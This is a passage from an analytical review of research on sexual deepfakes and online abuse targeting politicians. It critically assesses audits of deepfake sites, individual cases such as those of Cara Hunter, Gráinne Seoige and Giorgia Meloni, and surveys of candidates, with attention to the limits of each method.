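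Perceived migration background is the least reliable of these measures. The American researchers had lawmakers' self-identified ethnicity, but for the EU audit Shultz used Nationalize.io, a tool that guesses someone's nationality from their name. This is partly reasonable because a harasser may also judge by the name. But naming customs differ across 27 countries, a difficulty Shultz acknowledges. Wrong guesses tend to hide a real effect, so the eight-country study's finding that migration background predicted little is not good evidence that ethnic-minority politicians face no extra abuse.

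### Eight live cases among fifty

News coverage of the audits often makes them sound simpler than they are. ABC Color's *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026), a news-agency report in a Paraguayan paper, states that at least 46 women MEPs and four men had appeared in fake pornographic images made with AI. Shultz and colleagues had written that the 50 were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and most of them belong in the second half of that phrase:

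| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery, live on a site | 8 |
| A gateway page | 22 |
| An active page under the MEP's name, photographs to work from, or a forum request | 11 |
| A search result whose content had gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result from a site that authorities had removed | 26 |

The rows add up to 104 because many MEPs appear in more than one. Even with no overlap, the first three rows would cover only 41 of the 50 MEPs. So at least nine, and possibly as many as 28, had only leftover search results recorded for them.

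All eight MEPs in live imagery were women, about one in 35 women MEPs, which is far fewer than one in six. The national audit shows a similar drop. Rochel (2026) reports in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that the researchers found fake sexual images or videos directly in 38 cases, about a quarter of the 147 MPs in the headline.

Some of those 38 may not involve AI. Shultz notes that fewer than ten of the live depictions of women could have been made with Photoshop, but included them in the count. Another "live depiction" was not an image but a downloadable AI model of one politician's likeness, which can produce any number of images.

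The other categories still matter. A gateway page may display no deepfakes, but visitors can use it to make one that no audit will find. A leftover search result may be the only trace of a deepfake that is no longer online. Shultz and colleagues acknowledge that it may also be spam, since site owners sometimes use a well-known name just to attract visitors from search engines. At least eight MEPs appear in sexual deepfakes, and the names of 50 turn up somewhere in this trade.

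Search results that remain after the authorities seize a site are easier to interpret, because it's clear what the site hosted and that it is gone. The authorities seized CFake, a large host of sexual deepfakes, and took it offline in June 2026. More than a month later, Shultz's search for national MPs still returned 47 records from it through Google. In the last week of September, results from the site still came up for ten MEPs.

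The Manhattan District Attorney seized eight other domains shortly before the September audit came out. Shultz wrote then that the seizure had ended the exposure of 19 national MPs, but in the late-September search, Google still returned results from recently seized New York domains for ten MEPs. Although the images were no longer accessible, someone who looked up one of these politicians on the right search engine could still see a result connecting the name with a deepfake site. An ordinary Google search may rank such results very low or omit them.

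### Paris Hilton's count

The media personality Paris Hilton gave a much higher American figure on 17 November 2026, saying that 83 of the 156 women in Congress (53 percent) "have sexual deepfakes online right now". She was at the Capitol to press the House of Representatives to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes of them, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

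Her team compiled the number to prepare for the meetings, according to *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026) from YAC News, an activist outlet. The team doesn't appear to have published its method, so outsiders can't tell which sites it searched, whether it excluded namesakes, or whether it counted a gateway page as a deepfake. The figure is best treated as a campaign's claim until someone can check it.

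Hilton also has a commercial interest in the subject. In the Newsweek article *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough*, Hilton (2026) describes being chief advocacy officer of Loti, a company that was launching an app to help people find their faces online. None of this makes the figure of 83 wrong. Hilton says Loti helped identify more than 105,000 sexual deepfakes of her. If her team used similar technology on members of Congress, it could have found images that carry no name, which a name search would have missed, so 83 could conceivably be closer to the truth than the 2024 count.

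Comparing the 83 with the 25 women from 2024 can't support YAC News's conclusion that the number has more than tripled. The two figures come from different teams and different Congresses, and there is no sign that the teams used the same sites or definitions. Several of the best-known hosts, including MrDeepFakes and CFake, have also closed since the first audit, and Shultz believes that much of the activity has moved out of sight.

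For the same reasons, the four audits don't form a trend either. To show growth, researchers would have to repeat the same search at regular intervals, using fixed categories, and report live images separately from old records.

### Do laws reduce exposure?

Shultz's two studies of national legislators had different results on the effect of deepfake laws. In the eight-country study, legislators were "meaningfully less likely" to appear on deepfake sites if their country had an explicit law against this kind of abuse, and Shultz suggested a mild deterrent effect. In the 27-country audit, a specific law on deepfakes made no visible difference.

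The small number of countries may explain the result. A law applies to everyone in a parliament, so 2,200 legislators provide only eight independent observations of what laws do. Two countries with laws could produce the whole result if they had little exposure for some other reason, such as a language that few users of these sites speak. Twenty-seven countries are better, but with 147 affected MPs spread across them, a modest effect could still go unnoticed.

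The broader audit may also have hidden a real benefit of laws against deepfakes. It counted a politician as exposed even when the fake had been removed, for as long as a dead search result stayed in Google's index. A country whose law got every fake removed could therefore look no better than a country that did nothing. A law that punishes people for sharing fakes also might not affect gateway pages, because those display ordinary photographs.

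Timing could also matter, since Italy's offence dates only from October 2025, nine months before the search, and older images can stay online long after a law passes. Some parliaments may have legislated because their members were already targets, in which case a comparison at a single point in time would make the laws look useless or even harmful. National laws also have limited reach when the site, its owner and the person who made the fake are all abroad.

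Shultz attributes the 27-country result to poor enforcement rather than bad policy. That's plausible, but the audit didn't measure enforcement. It didn't compare prosecutions or how quickly sites responded to orders, so it can't distinguish a good law that nobody enforces from a law that wouldn't work even if enforced.

The larger audit deserves more weight than the preliminary study, and it does not support the idea that passing a law is enough to protect politicians. It is not yet known whether laws reduce the number of live fakes. A test could count only live images in the same countries before and after their laws took effect, but the 38 such cases across the whole EU may be too few for a clear answer.

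## Documented cases against candidates and officials

Audits can count the names on deepfake sites, but researchers have to look at individual cases to learn how a fake reached voters or what the politician did about it. Between February and June 2025, Stephan collected 100 cases from 14 countries for New America, a US think tank, by searching for English-language reports of sexual fakes aimed at politicians and other public officials.

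### A hundred cases from 14 countries

Three of the 100 targets were men: the governor of São Paulo, a former South Korean president and a member of the US Congress. The women ranged from presidential candidates to ambassadors, civil servants and city commissioners. At least 42 cases occurred during election campaigns or at other critical political moments. In most of the 100 cases, someone had put the target's face onto existing material, often pornography.

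Information on how the fakes spread is incomplete because Stephan had to rely on other people's reports. The accounts identified in those reports were often fake, and some impersonated a credible person such as a journalist. The fakes themselves usually appeared on several platforms, which in most cases eventually removed them.

Many targets had to deal with a fake while campaigning. In Brazil, the candidates Letícia Arsenio and Loreny Caetano posted videos debunking and condemning the material. One city council candidate and two mayoral candidates went to the police during the election season, and another mayoral candidate filed a criminal complaint with the electoral court.

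The 100 cases probably represent fewer than 100 separate attacks. The American Sunlight Project never published the names of the 26 members of Congress it found on deepfake sites, so the congressman in Stephan's collection is most likely the one man from that audit. If Stephan counted each member separately, the audit supplied 26 cases. One website hosted fakes of more than 30 British politicians, and an Australian civil servant made fakes of at least 16 colleagues. These three discoveries could account for more than 70 of the 100 cases. The collection is still a good guide to the range of people targeted, but its percentages may largely reflect where a few investigators happened to look.

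### Two candidates in Northern Ireland

In April 2022, Cara Hunter was defending her Northern Ireland Assembly seat for the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP). Less than three weeks before the election, a stranger messaged her to ask whether she was the woman in a video on WhatsApp, she recalls in The Guardian's *‘It was extremely pornographic’* (2025). The video showed a woman performing a sex act while doing a handstand. People forwarded it thousands of times. Strangers sent Hunter abuse, and a man in the street asked her for oral sex.

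Her party advised her to say nothing, because a press release would put her name next to the word "pornography" and send more people looking for the video. The police told her that nobody had committed a crime and that they lacked the technology and expertise to investigate. She traced the original film herself by running screenshots through a reverse image search. She then campaigned as normal, won by 14 votes and went public only after the election. Three years later she still didn't know who had made the fake, according to the BBC's *Creator of deepfake images of MLA yet to be found*.

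It's doubtful that the video was a deepfake. Later accounts, including the BBC's, describe it as one, with Hunter's face digitally placed over another woman's. But The Irish Times' *Online abuse* (2022), published about two months after the video appeared, describes a 44-second clip cut from an American pornographic film in which the woman's face was obscured. The message with the clip also included photographs of Hunter putting up election posters and wearing a bikini. The Guardian's *‘Cruel and malicious’* (2022) also reports that trolls "falsely claimed" the clip showed Hunter, and doesn't mention AI.

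Hunter remembers "a woman who seemed to have my face", so a face swap remains possible. But if the early reports are right, one of the best-known AI attacks on a candidate was carried out without AI, using a real clip and some photographs. Hunter's distress would be just as real, but the case would not be evidence of what AI has added to harassment.

Diane Forsythe of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) faced a similar smear in the same election. A Sunday newspaper rang her party about a pornographic video falsely said to show her. The paper didn't publish the story, but the video spread widely less than a week before the vote, and someone put explicit screenshots beside pictures of her election posters. Her party took the opposite approach to Hunter's and issued a statement that condemned the material and threatened prosecution for anyone who shared it. Forsythe also won, and six weeks later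 she was still receiving messages about the video. There are only two cases and both candidates won, so it's impossible to say whether silence or a public denial works better.

Hunter has wondered whether somebody targeted her for being a Catholic nationalist. Aoife Clements, who ran a group that promotes women in Northern Irish politics, blamed a mixture of misogyny and sectarianism in The Irish Times' *Advocacy group condemns use of fake porn to harass female election candidates* (2022). But the other woman was from the DUP, a unionist party on the opposite side of Northern Ireland's main political divide, so hostility to one community can't explain both attacks. Each could have had its own sectarian motive, but that is hard to establish without knowing who was responsible. The motive is much clearer in the clips of Arooj Shah, the Oldham council leader, because the exaggerated South Asian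 accent was itself racist.

### An Irish candidate and the WhatsApp groups

Gráinne Seoige, a former television presenter, stood for the Fianna Fáil party in Galway West in Ireland's 2024 general election. Midway through the campaign, people close to her warned her that an AI-made sexual image of her was circulating on WhatsApp. She kept quiet, carried on canvassing and lost. In *Gráinne Seoige*, an interview with the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, she says she regrets her silence because it protected the people responsible.

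The police investigation stalled. Sharing such an image without consent had been a crime in Ireland since 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Gráinne Seoige calls on Government to pass law* (2026), but some people who had the image refused to tell the gardaí, the Irish police, where they got it. Gráinne Seoige later told a parliamentary committee that the gardaí didn't have enough power to identify the perpetrators or to make anyone else identify them, according to RTÉ's *AI deepfakes could be 21st century 'abuse scandal', Seoige tells cttee*.

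A fake shared in a private messaging app can be harder to trace than one on a public platform, where investigators can at least see which account posted it. They may have to trace it back from one recipient to the next, and the search can end if one person refuses to say who sent it. According to The Journal's *Gráinne Seoige to tell TDs non-consensual sexual images could be 'abuse scandal'*, Seoige said people had shared the images hundreds, if not thousands, of times, yet the law and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, left her to identify everyone in the chain. She made a formal complaint about Meta's "slow, procedural and inadequate" responses.

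For months after the election, Seoige wore a surgical mask to go shopping. Advertiser.ie's *Seoige speaks on election nightmare* quotes her statement that she has withdrawn from political life and does not intend to stand again. The image may have helped drive her out, but she had also just lost an election, and many losing candidates never run again. Her experience could also affect other women's decisions, because she told RTÉ that she would be very reluctant to encourage any woman who asked her about standing.

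### Thirty politicians on one website

During Britain's 2024 election campaign, Channel 4 News found about 400 altered pictures of more than 30 politicians on a sexually explicit website. They included Angela Rayner, then Labour's deputy leader, and the former Conservative home secretary Priti Patel. The site had more than 12.6 million visitors in three months, according to Stylist's *More than 30 female MPs have been targeted by deepfakes*. Screenshot Media's *More than 30 female UK politicians targeted by deepfake porn campaign* reports that 9 percent of them, or about 1.1 million, came from the UK.

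The investigation was reported during the campaign, but many of the images had been online for years. The site's users appeared to have used AI to undress about a dozen of the politicians, according to *‘Form of violence’*, an AFP report published by The Star. Other politicians' heads had been pasted onto naked bodies with Photoshop.

The British images seem much less likely than the Hunter video to have lost anyone votes, because visitors to this site had gone looking for such pictures, while Hunter's neighbours received the video on their phones. The images still did harm. CARE's *Top politicians were victims of deepfake pornography* (2024) reports that Dehenna Davison, a Conservative MP who stood down at that election, called the experience "quite violating". Many of the others chose not to comment.

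Fakes that aren't sexual are often easier to rebut. In one fake video, the MP George Freeman appeared to defect from the Conservatives. Fact-checkers matched his clothes and background to a genuine YouTube video from April 2020. The maker of the fake said it was meant to show that people can't tell fact from fiction, according to Hello Rayo's *Fake AI video of Norfolk MP sparks police action*. In Ireland, a fake showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, and Trinity College Dublin reports that it drew tens of thousands of views on Facebook before Meta removed it. Connolly could disprove it by continuing to campaign. A woman in a fake sex video has no such simple proof, and to deny it she has to talk about the video.

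### Giorgia Meloni's long court case

In 2020 Giorgia Meloni, then an Italian opposition MP, complained to the police about pornographic videos that put her face on actresses' bodies. The videos stayed on an American site for several months and drew millions of views, according to ANSA (2024). *Sassari*, a notice from the Italian state police (Polizia di Stato), records that by 2021 police had reported two men from Sassari, Sardinia, to prosecutors. The men were father and son. Investigators believed that the son had made the videos and that the father owned the telephone account used to publish them, L'Unione Sarda reports.

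The charge was defamation. The father chose probation, and the son's trial continued. Meloni, who had since become prime minister, testified by video link. She said she found what had happened intolerable (L'Unione Sarda, *Hard video with Giorgia Meloni's face, the prime minister*). She asked for €100,000 in damages, or €150,000 according to another L'Unione Sarda article (*Sassari, trial for fake sex videos of Prime Minister Meloni*), and promised to give the money to women who had suffered violence. The prosecution's request for two months in prison became public on 4 December 2026, and a verdict was due in January (Caputo, 2026, *Deepfake hot con il volto di Giorgia Meloni*).

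This case was unusually easy to pursue because the police had suspects within about a year, the suspects lived in Italy, and the victim later became prime minister. Even so, the verdict will have taken more than six years and will come long after any election the videos might have affected.

When a fake picture of Meloni in lingerie went viral in spring 2026, she reposted it herself, as Adnkronos' *Meloni mezza nuda sul letto?* (2026) reports, and later used it to argue for compulsory labels on AI-made content. She was concerned that people would think the picture was real and ask whether a prime minister should present herself that way. In October she registered her voice with the trademark office to protect it against AI cloning, according to L'Unione Sarda's *«Io sono Giorgia Meloni»* (2026).

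Hunter's party had feared that publicity would draw more viewers to the video. Meloni risked much less by drawing attention to a picture that was already circulating widely. As prime minister, she could also be sure that her version of events would get coverage, which few local candidates could count on.

### Fakes of two politicians in Pakistan

Azma Bukhari is the information minister of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. A fabricated video put her face on the sexualised body of an Indian actor and spread quickly on social media. Bukhari felt "shattered" and didn't appear in public for days. After some hesitation, she took her case to the High Court in Lahore. The Star reported in 2025 that Pakistan had no law against sexual deepfakes.

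Stephan counts four cases in which the maker of a fake exploited local ideas about how women should behave. Such fakes can put a woman in physical danger, because in some countries people murder women for breaking expectations of modesty.

Fake videos can damage a politician's reputation without being sexually explicit. In Pakistan, one showed the lawmaker Meena Majeed hugging an unrelated male minister in public, which many people in a conservative Muslim society would consider immoral. Searches of pornography sites and software that detects nudity would both miss this video. Researchers who count only explicit images are therefore likely to underestimate the problem in places where milder ones can ruin a reputation.

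### Local politicians in Florida and Queensland

Sabrina Javellana was one of the youngest elected officials in Florida's history when sexual deepfakes of her appeared. While still in office, she made her social media accounts private, began dressing differently for official events and stopped walking alone after dark. She was confident she could win again but decided not to run because she felt safer out of the public eye.

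Javellana's confidence that she would win makes hers the strongest case of someone leaving politics because of fakes, since politicians who expect to lose have another obvious reason to leave. She has also given specific reasons for her decision, including the legal costs. But this is her own account of her motives, and nobody can know whether she would have stayed without the fakes.

Helen Blackburn, the mayor of Bundaberg in Queensland, Australia, became the subject of an AI-made series in the style of the cartoon *South Park* after she announced her council's budget in 2026. One episode featured the Grim Reaper. In Woods, *Women for Election survey*, Blackburn said that one commenter hoped she would die of a heart attack and another wrote about needing only two bullets. The harassment spread across several platforms and extended to her partner and his past relationships.

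A cartoon that makes fun of a mayor's budget is ordinary political satire, and a ban on this kind of series would also block plenty of fair criticism. The most explicit threats came from people commenting under the clips, which didn't require AI. But the series gave hostile people a reason to gather, and new episodes could keep bringing them back. Blackburn has considered resigning, but she has faced various kinds of online abuse since 2020, so the AI series can't be the whole explanation.

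### Violent synthetic threats

Some fake images show the target dying. Hsu (2025), in *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising*, describes pictures sent to the Australian activist Caitlin Roper that showed her hanging from a noose and screaming in flames. Others showed her colleagues at the campaign group Collective Shout decapitated, flayed or fed into a wood chipper. Roper, who was herself sent hundreds of the posts, linked the abuse to the group's campaign against video games that glorify rape and torture.

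X removed some of the images and accounts but told Roper that other posts showing her violent death were within its rules. The Star reports that when she published some examples herself, X temporarily locked her account for gratuitous gore. Some of the harassers said they had used Grok to make the pictures and to find out how to reach the women at home or in local cafés. These claims may be true, but the harassers also had a reason to exaggerate what they knew, because they were trying to frighten the women.

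Roper isn't a politician, and well-documented cases against officeholders are rare. One is the video of the British MP Jess Asato. People sometimes also cite a video sent to the Florida judge Jennifer Johnson in 2023, which showed a figure that looked and walked like her being hacked and shot to death. Its maker most likely used a tool for customising characters in the video game *Grand Theft Auto 5*, so a determined person could already make a personalised murder video without generative AI. Some outlets have nonetheless called the video AI-generated.

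Generative AI has made violent videos easier to produce and more realistic. The New York Times tested Sora, OpenAI's video app, and got footage of a gunman in a bloody classroom. Grok readily added a gunshot wound to a photograph of a real person. One YouTube channel carried more than 40 realistic videos of women being shot, which experts thought were probably AI-made. YouTube closed the channel after the newspaper asked about it.

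These examples show that the tools can make convincing threats and that people are using them, but not how often politicians receive such threats. Audits of deepfake sites don't measure this either, because people who want to frighten a politician usually send the video to her or post it where she will see it.

### Causes and missing cases

Cases are good evidence of how a fake spreads, what follows and how it affects the target, but much weaker evidence of what caused later political events. For example, after Georgian President Salomé Zourabichvili pardoned the founder of an opposition television channel, manipulated images on Facebook showed her as a prostitute, with calls for her removal. The ruling party began impeachment proceedings three months after the pardon. The images may have added to the hostility, but the party would probably have acted without them because the pardon had already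 turned it against her.

Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023) argue in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* that it is difficult to identify any single deepfake as the source of a political harm, because voters and politicians also see many other messages. It is also difficult to attribute someone's decision to leave politics to a single video. Hunter told The Guardian in 2025 that she didn't know whether she would stand in May 2027. She feared another attack, but she also held the most marginal seat in Northern Ireland and had a health condition that made her parents want her to avoid stress.

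Collections of cases also over-represent famous people and incidents reported in English. Walker and colleagues started their database of political deepfakes with videos and images mainly from the United States. They found these through English-language news and social media, then followed links from one report to the next. This method works well for fakes that have already attracted attention, but it will usually miss a fake of a council candidate that circulated in one WhatsApp group, or a case reported only in Urdu or Portuguese.

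Even cases that become public often do so late. Seoige's image circulated during the 2024 campaign, but the AI Incident Database dates the incident to 16 February 2025, the date of the earliest precisely dated public report its editors had found. They created the entry only in March 2026. Sorting cases by either date would place this one after the election. Seoige was already well known in Ireland and chose to speak out. A less prominent candidate who lost and never mentioned the image would probably not appear in any database.

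## Surveys of politicians and candidates

An anonymous survey can reach politicians who never go public, such as a losing council candidate who told nobody about a fake. It can also put the same questions to everyone, which a collection of news reports can't do. In most recent surveys, at least half of the politicians who answered had faced abuse. Very few surveys include questions about AI, so the surveys as a whole are much better evidence that abuse is common than that AI has added to it.

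### How many report abuse

The Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, surveys candidates after polling day. Of those who answered after England's local elections in May 2026, 55 percent had faced intimidation or abuse during the campaign, up from 47 percent a year earlier. *The abuse that threatens democracy* (Black, 2026), a councillor's blog post that quotes the Independent, adds that 39 percent had received unacceptable messages on social media. Only 15 percent of those targeted had told the police.

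The rise from 47 to 55 percent may be real, but different councils hold elections each year, so the two groups of candidates were not standing in the same places. Lepone (2026), in *Rise in local election abuse prompts call for stronger protections*, puts the increase at 34 percent, but these figures give a rise of eight points, or about 17 percent.

Survey results also depend heavily on the question. The Electoral Commission's *No place for abuse and intimidation at May elections* (2026) puts the share of candidates who experienced "harassment or security threats" at the 2025 local elections at 61 percent, while the later report gives 47 percent for the same elections. Figures for the 2024 general election also differ. Price's *Electoral Commission calls for 'honest' and 'respectful' Senedd election* reports that just over half of the candidates surveyed said they had faced abuse or intimidation.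 The BBC's *Over half of general election candidates faced abuse* reports that two-thirds of the 717 candidates who responded said they had faced online abuse alone. Those two shares can't come from the same question put to the same people.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, ran the broadest recent survey. It found that 71 percent of 519 members of parliament (MPs) had experienced violence from the public (IPU, *New IPU report*, 2026). To recruit them, the researchers emailed every member of the national parliaments of Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands, and wrote to 3,390 current and former MPs picked at random from the IPU's worldwide database, according to the full report, *When the public turns hostile* (Bergia and Weinberg, 2026).

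In this survey, "violence" includes insults and false stories as well as threats and assaults. In Argentina, 77 percent of respondents reported online violence in the past year, but this was mostly insults (72 percent), and 23 percent reported threats. The headline figure also mixes two periods, because the five national surveys covered the past year and the worldwide one covered the respondent's whole career.

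In Germany, the Technical University of Munich and HateAid, an organisation that works against online hate, surveyed 1,114 politically active people between April and October 2024. Two-thirds were politicians at regional level or above, and most of the rest were activists. HateAid's *Under attack & abandoned* (2025) reports that 58 percent had faced hostility online and stresses that the sample is not representative. Among those who had faced online hostility, 71 percent had also faced attacks offline, compared with 47 percent of those who had not. Online abuse may lead to offline attacks, but well-known people probably also get more of both.

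The highest recent figure comes from Australia, where Women for Election, a group that promotes women in politics, published a survey of 110 women in August 2026. About half held elected office, and the others were seeking or considering it. The group's *A threat to gender equity and democratic representation* reports that 89 percent had experienced online abuse or intimidation related to their political participation. About half of those women reported the abuse to someone, and 69 percent of those who did (only about 32 people) were dissatisfied with the response, according to Women's Agenda's *Women silenced* (2026).

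The results of earlier surveys vary even more. In surveys covered by Bergia and Weinberg's review, 33 percent of 1,495 candidates at Britain's 2017 general election reported harassment, and 98 percent of 54 New Zealand MPs reported harassment on social media. Most of the British candidates never became MPs, and many were probably little known. Collignon and Rüdig, who conducted the British survey, later told a parliamentary committee that the problem seemed to be intensifying (*Written evidence from Dr Sofia Collignon and Dr Wolfgang Rüdig*).

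### Why volunteers overstate prevalence

People choose whether to answer these surveys, and someone who has had a bad experience has more reason to do so. Suppose 400 of 1,000 candidates have faced abuse. If 30 percent of them respond and only 15 percent of the other 600 do, the researchers get 120 replies from people who faced abuse and 90 from people who didn't. In that case, 57 percent of respondents have faced abuse, compared with 40 percent of all candidates.

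This error can be larger when the response rate is lower. In Argentina, 159 of 329 legislators answered, or 48 percent. The share of the whole congress that had faced online violence could be anywhere from 37 percent, if none of the nonrespondents had, to 89 percent, if all of them had. The IPU's worldwide survey got 115 replies from its 3,390 contacts, a response rate of about 3 percent. Two-thirds of those who replied, 76 people, reported violence, but the rate among MPs in general could be almost anything. Bergia and Weinberg therefore call the worldwide results exploratory.

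Surveys can also undercount abuse, because some MPs may stay silent out of fear or shame, and a survey of sitting politicians misses anyone who has already left office because of abuse. The bias towards overcounting is probably stronger in surveys that people know to be about abuse, such as the German and Australian ones. An organisation that campaigns on the subject is also likely to reach people who already care about it.

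Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than its headline figure. If men and women who have faced abuse are equally keen to answer, the gap between them will be roughly right even when both percentages are too high. But nobody can check that assumption without knowing something about the people who didn't reply.

### Content and volume

Women often report more abuse than men. In the German survey, 63 percent of women and 53 percent of men said they had faced online hostility. In Argentina, 82 percent of women and 70 percent of men reported online violence. However, researchers who count hostile messages usually find similar rates for both sexes, according to *Are Online Trolls Taking a Toll on Women's Political Representation* (Jarman, 2026). One suggested explanation is that women politicians are more sensitive to abuse.

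A better explanation is that counts measure only how much hostility someone receives, while people answering a survey also consider its content. Suppose two councillors each get 1,000 replies, 50 of them hostile. The man's hostile replies call him a liar and an idiot, while the woman's include 20 remarks about her body and three rape threats. Both councillors have a hostility rate of 5 percent, but the woman has good reason to say her experience was worse.

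Jarman reports that hostility towards women is up to twice as likely to be about their gender as hostility towards men, and that gender-based hostility contains more threats, insults and sexually explicit language than other hostility. In Germany, almost a quarter of the women who had faced online hostility had received threats of sexual violence, compared with 3 percent of the men. Men more often reported other threats of physical violence, such as beatings or murder (51 percent, against 43 percent of women).

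The sensitivity theory also fits badly with surveys in which women don't report more abuse than men. The University of Basel's *Online abuse pushes women out of politics* (2025) describes a survey of members of the youth wings of all the major Swiss parties. Young men and women reported harassment about equally often, but women were much more likely to get sexist or sexualised comments, including claims that their sex made them incompetent. In a 2018 study of 180 British MPs, which Bergia and Weinberg cite, women reported less online abuse than men overall but significantly more sexual and racial abuse. If women just had a lower threshold for calling something abuse, they should have reported more of it in these surveys too.

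Counts also usually measure the share of messages that are hostile, while surveys measure the share of people who have had at least one bad experience. One study of 270,000 tweets during the Brexit debate classed 2.57 percent as abusive or hateful. At that rate, a politician who receives 1,000 tweets a week gets about 26 abusive or hateful ones. Nearly every busy politician could therefore truthfully report abuse even though the great majority of messages are civil.

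Surveys and counts of online abuse each capture things the other misses. Most counts use software to detect abusive language in public posts, so they leave out emails and private messages and may miss veiled threats. Survey respondents can report all of these, but they have to remember them and may disagree about what qualifies as abuse. Counting hostile words is especially unhelpful for sexual fakes, because one image with a polite caption can do more harm than many insults.

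### Race, religion, sexuality and disability

Surveys fairly consistently find more abuse of politicians from minorities. *Learning from the 2026 elections* (Lowther, 2026) reports that candidates in the Electoral Commission's 2026 survey were more likely to experience abuse if they were women, came from an ethnic minority, had a disability or were standing for the right-wing party Reform UK. *Commission demands end to candidate abuse ahead of May polls* (Eichler, 2026) reports that women and ethnic minority candidates also faced the most severe abuse in 2025, and Price reports that abusers particularly targeted both groups in 2024. All three surveys relied on volunteers, but the same pattern in three elections is unlikely to be chance.

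In the IPU's worldwide survey, 44 of the 52 MPs who said they belonged to a historically disadvantaged group had experienced violence (85 percent), compared with 32 of the other 63 (51 percent), an odds ratio of about 5. In Argentina, the odds ratio was 2.5 for online violence, and the researchers found no clear difference for offline violence.

These odds ratios are hard to interpret because membership of a disadvantaged group is such a broad category. It covers race, religion, sexual orientation, disability and social class, and women could also include themselves because of their gender. The direction of cause is also uncertain. An MP who receives racist or sexist abuse may become more likely to see herself as a member of a disadvantaged group, which would create a link between membership and abuse even if all MPs had started with the same risk.

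The best separate evidence is on race, and some of it comes from counts of messages. Amnesty International found that Black and Asian women MPs received 35 percent more abusive tweets than white women MPs before Britain's 2017 election. Nearly half of the abuse went to Diane Abbott, the country's first Black woman MP, so the group average is a poor guide to what any one member received. According to de Jong and Runderkamp (2025), about one in ten tweets to women politicians in the Netherlands contains hate or aggression, and women of colour get the most.

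De Jong and Runderkamp also held seven online focus groups with 37 women aged 18 to 35 who were considering politics. Women of colour expected a "double load" of sexist and racist attacks. The researchers recruited the women through two organisations that promote women in politics, so the participants had an unusually strong interest in standing. The focus groups can explain how the prospect of abuse deters women, but not how many women it affects.

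Surveys and counts of abuse diverge on sexuality much as they do for women. *Democracy Under Threat?*, a Democracy Volunteers survey of British local candidates, found that 39 percent of respondents had faced abuse or threats, and that LGBTQ+ people were among the most likely to be affected. The Australian National University's Gender Institute describes a comparison of more than 100,000 tweets from the 2022 federal election, covering eight openly queer politicians and eight others. The counts did not show more abuse of the queer politicians, although the researchers had expected them to. The content of the abuse may again explain part of the difference. An openly gay Argentine legislator told the IPU that as he became better known, attackers began accusing him of paedophilia.

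There is much less evidence on disability and religion. The Electoral Commission found more abuse of disabled candidates in 2026, but this is one survey, and some disabilities are much more visible to strangers than others. The IPU's results combine religious minorities with other groups, so it's impossible to tell how much extra abuse, for example, a Muslim or Jewish politician faces.

None of these surveys has published separate figures on AI-made abuse of minority politicians. The preliminary audit of deepfake sites in eight democracies found that migration background was a weak predictor of which politicians appeared on them. This doesn't contradict the surveys, because most racist abuse is not pornographic.

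### How politicians change their behaviour

Abuse makes many politicians less visible without making them quit. Among German politicians who had experienced online hostility, 66 percent of women and 53 percent of men limited their use of social media afterwards. Women were also more likely to have thought at least occasionally about giving up their position (49 percent, against 30 percent of men), and 22 percent of women and 10 percent of men saw leaving political work completely as an option.

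The Australian figures are higher. According to Women's Agenda, 82 percent of the women had changed their behaviour because of the abuse, and half had questioned whether to run again or whether they should have sought office at all. Women for Election also found that 94 percent believed online abuse was discouraging capable women from entering politics, but this is an opinion about other people and doesn't measure how many women stay out.

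Fear of abuse also affects people who haven't faced it themselves. In the Electoral Commission's survey of candidates who stood in 2025, 71 percent had avoided some campaign activity because they feared abuse, while 61 percent had experienced harassment or security threats. So at least 10 percent of respondents held back without having experienced either in that campaign. In 2026, some candidates avoided canvassing alone, and a third of respondents had considered not standing because of harassment or worries about future abuse. The survey went only to candidates, so all of them had stood in the end.

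The IPU asked MPs worldwide which actions they had considered. Of the 115 respondents, 33 had considered avoiding public statements, 20 had considered not running for office and seven had considered changing a vote out of fear. In Italy and the Netherlands, resignations and decisions not to run were extremely rare. More than half of the Dutch MPs said violence had not made them change their positions or censor themselves.

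Younger politicians may be easier to discourage. In the Basel survey, women were more likely than men to call their own experience of online abuse an obstacle to their political work and a reason to leave politics. Höhmann and Bailer, in *An Early Leak in the Pipeline*, contrast this with research on senior women politicians, whom online abuse does not seem to deter. Senior politicians may learn to cope, or this may be the selection effect again, with the women who couldn't tolerate the abuse leaving before they became senior. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish the two explanations.

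### What surveys ask about AI

Of these surveys, only the Australian one has a published figure for AI-made abuse. In it, 65 percent of the 110 women had either faced or seen deepfakes, other AI-made abuse or "manipulated content" aimed at women in public life. The figure doesn't show how many were targets themselves, since all 110 could have answered yes after seeing one widely shared fake of a well-known minister. "Manipulated content" could also include images edited without AI.

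UN Women asked a more useful question, but mainly of journalists, activists and human rights defenders. Its survey in late 2025 reached 641 women in 119 countries through the networks of UN agencies, a journalists' organisation and expert advisers. Like politicians, these women have a public role and opponents who want to silence them. But they don't need votes, and they can often take on less visible work without giving up their careers, so the results are at best a rough guide to politics.

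Six percent of these women, or roughly 38, had been the subject of deepfakes or manipulated images, according to Davies in *'Virtual rape'*. Twice as many had seen their personal images shared without their consent, and 41 percent had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse. Among journalists and media workers, 45 percent censored themselves, up from 30 percent in 2020, according to The Persistent's *A New Movement Wants to Silence Women In Public Life*. Much of that abuse had nothing to do with AI, so neither self-censorship figure measures the effect of deepfakes.

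The same survey included a broader question about AI. Seventy percent of the women reported experiencing online violence in their work, and 24 percent of those said some of it was generated or amplified by AI. That is about 17 percent of the whole sample, nearly three times the share who reported deepfakes or manipulated images.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
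| 110 women in Australian politics | Experienced or witnessed AI-made or manipulated content | 65% | Women's Agenda |
| 641 women in public roles, not mainly politicians | Were the subject of deepfakes or manipulated images | 6% | Davies |
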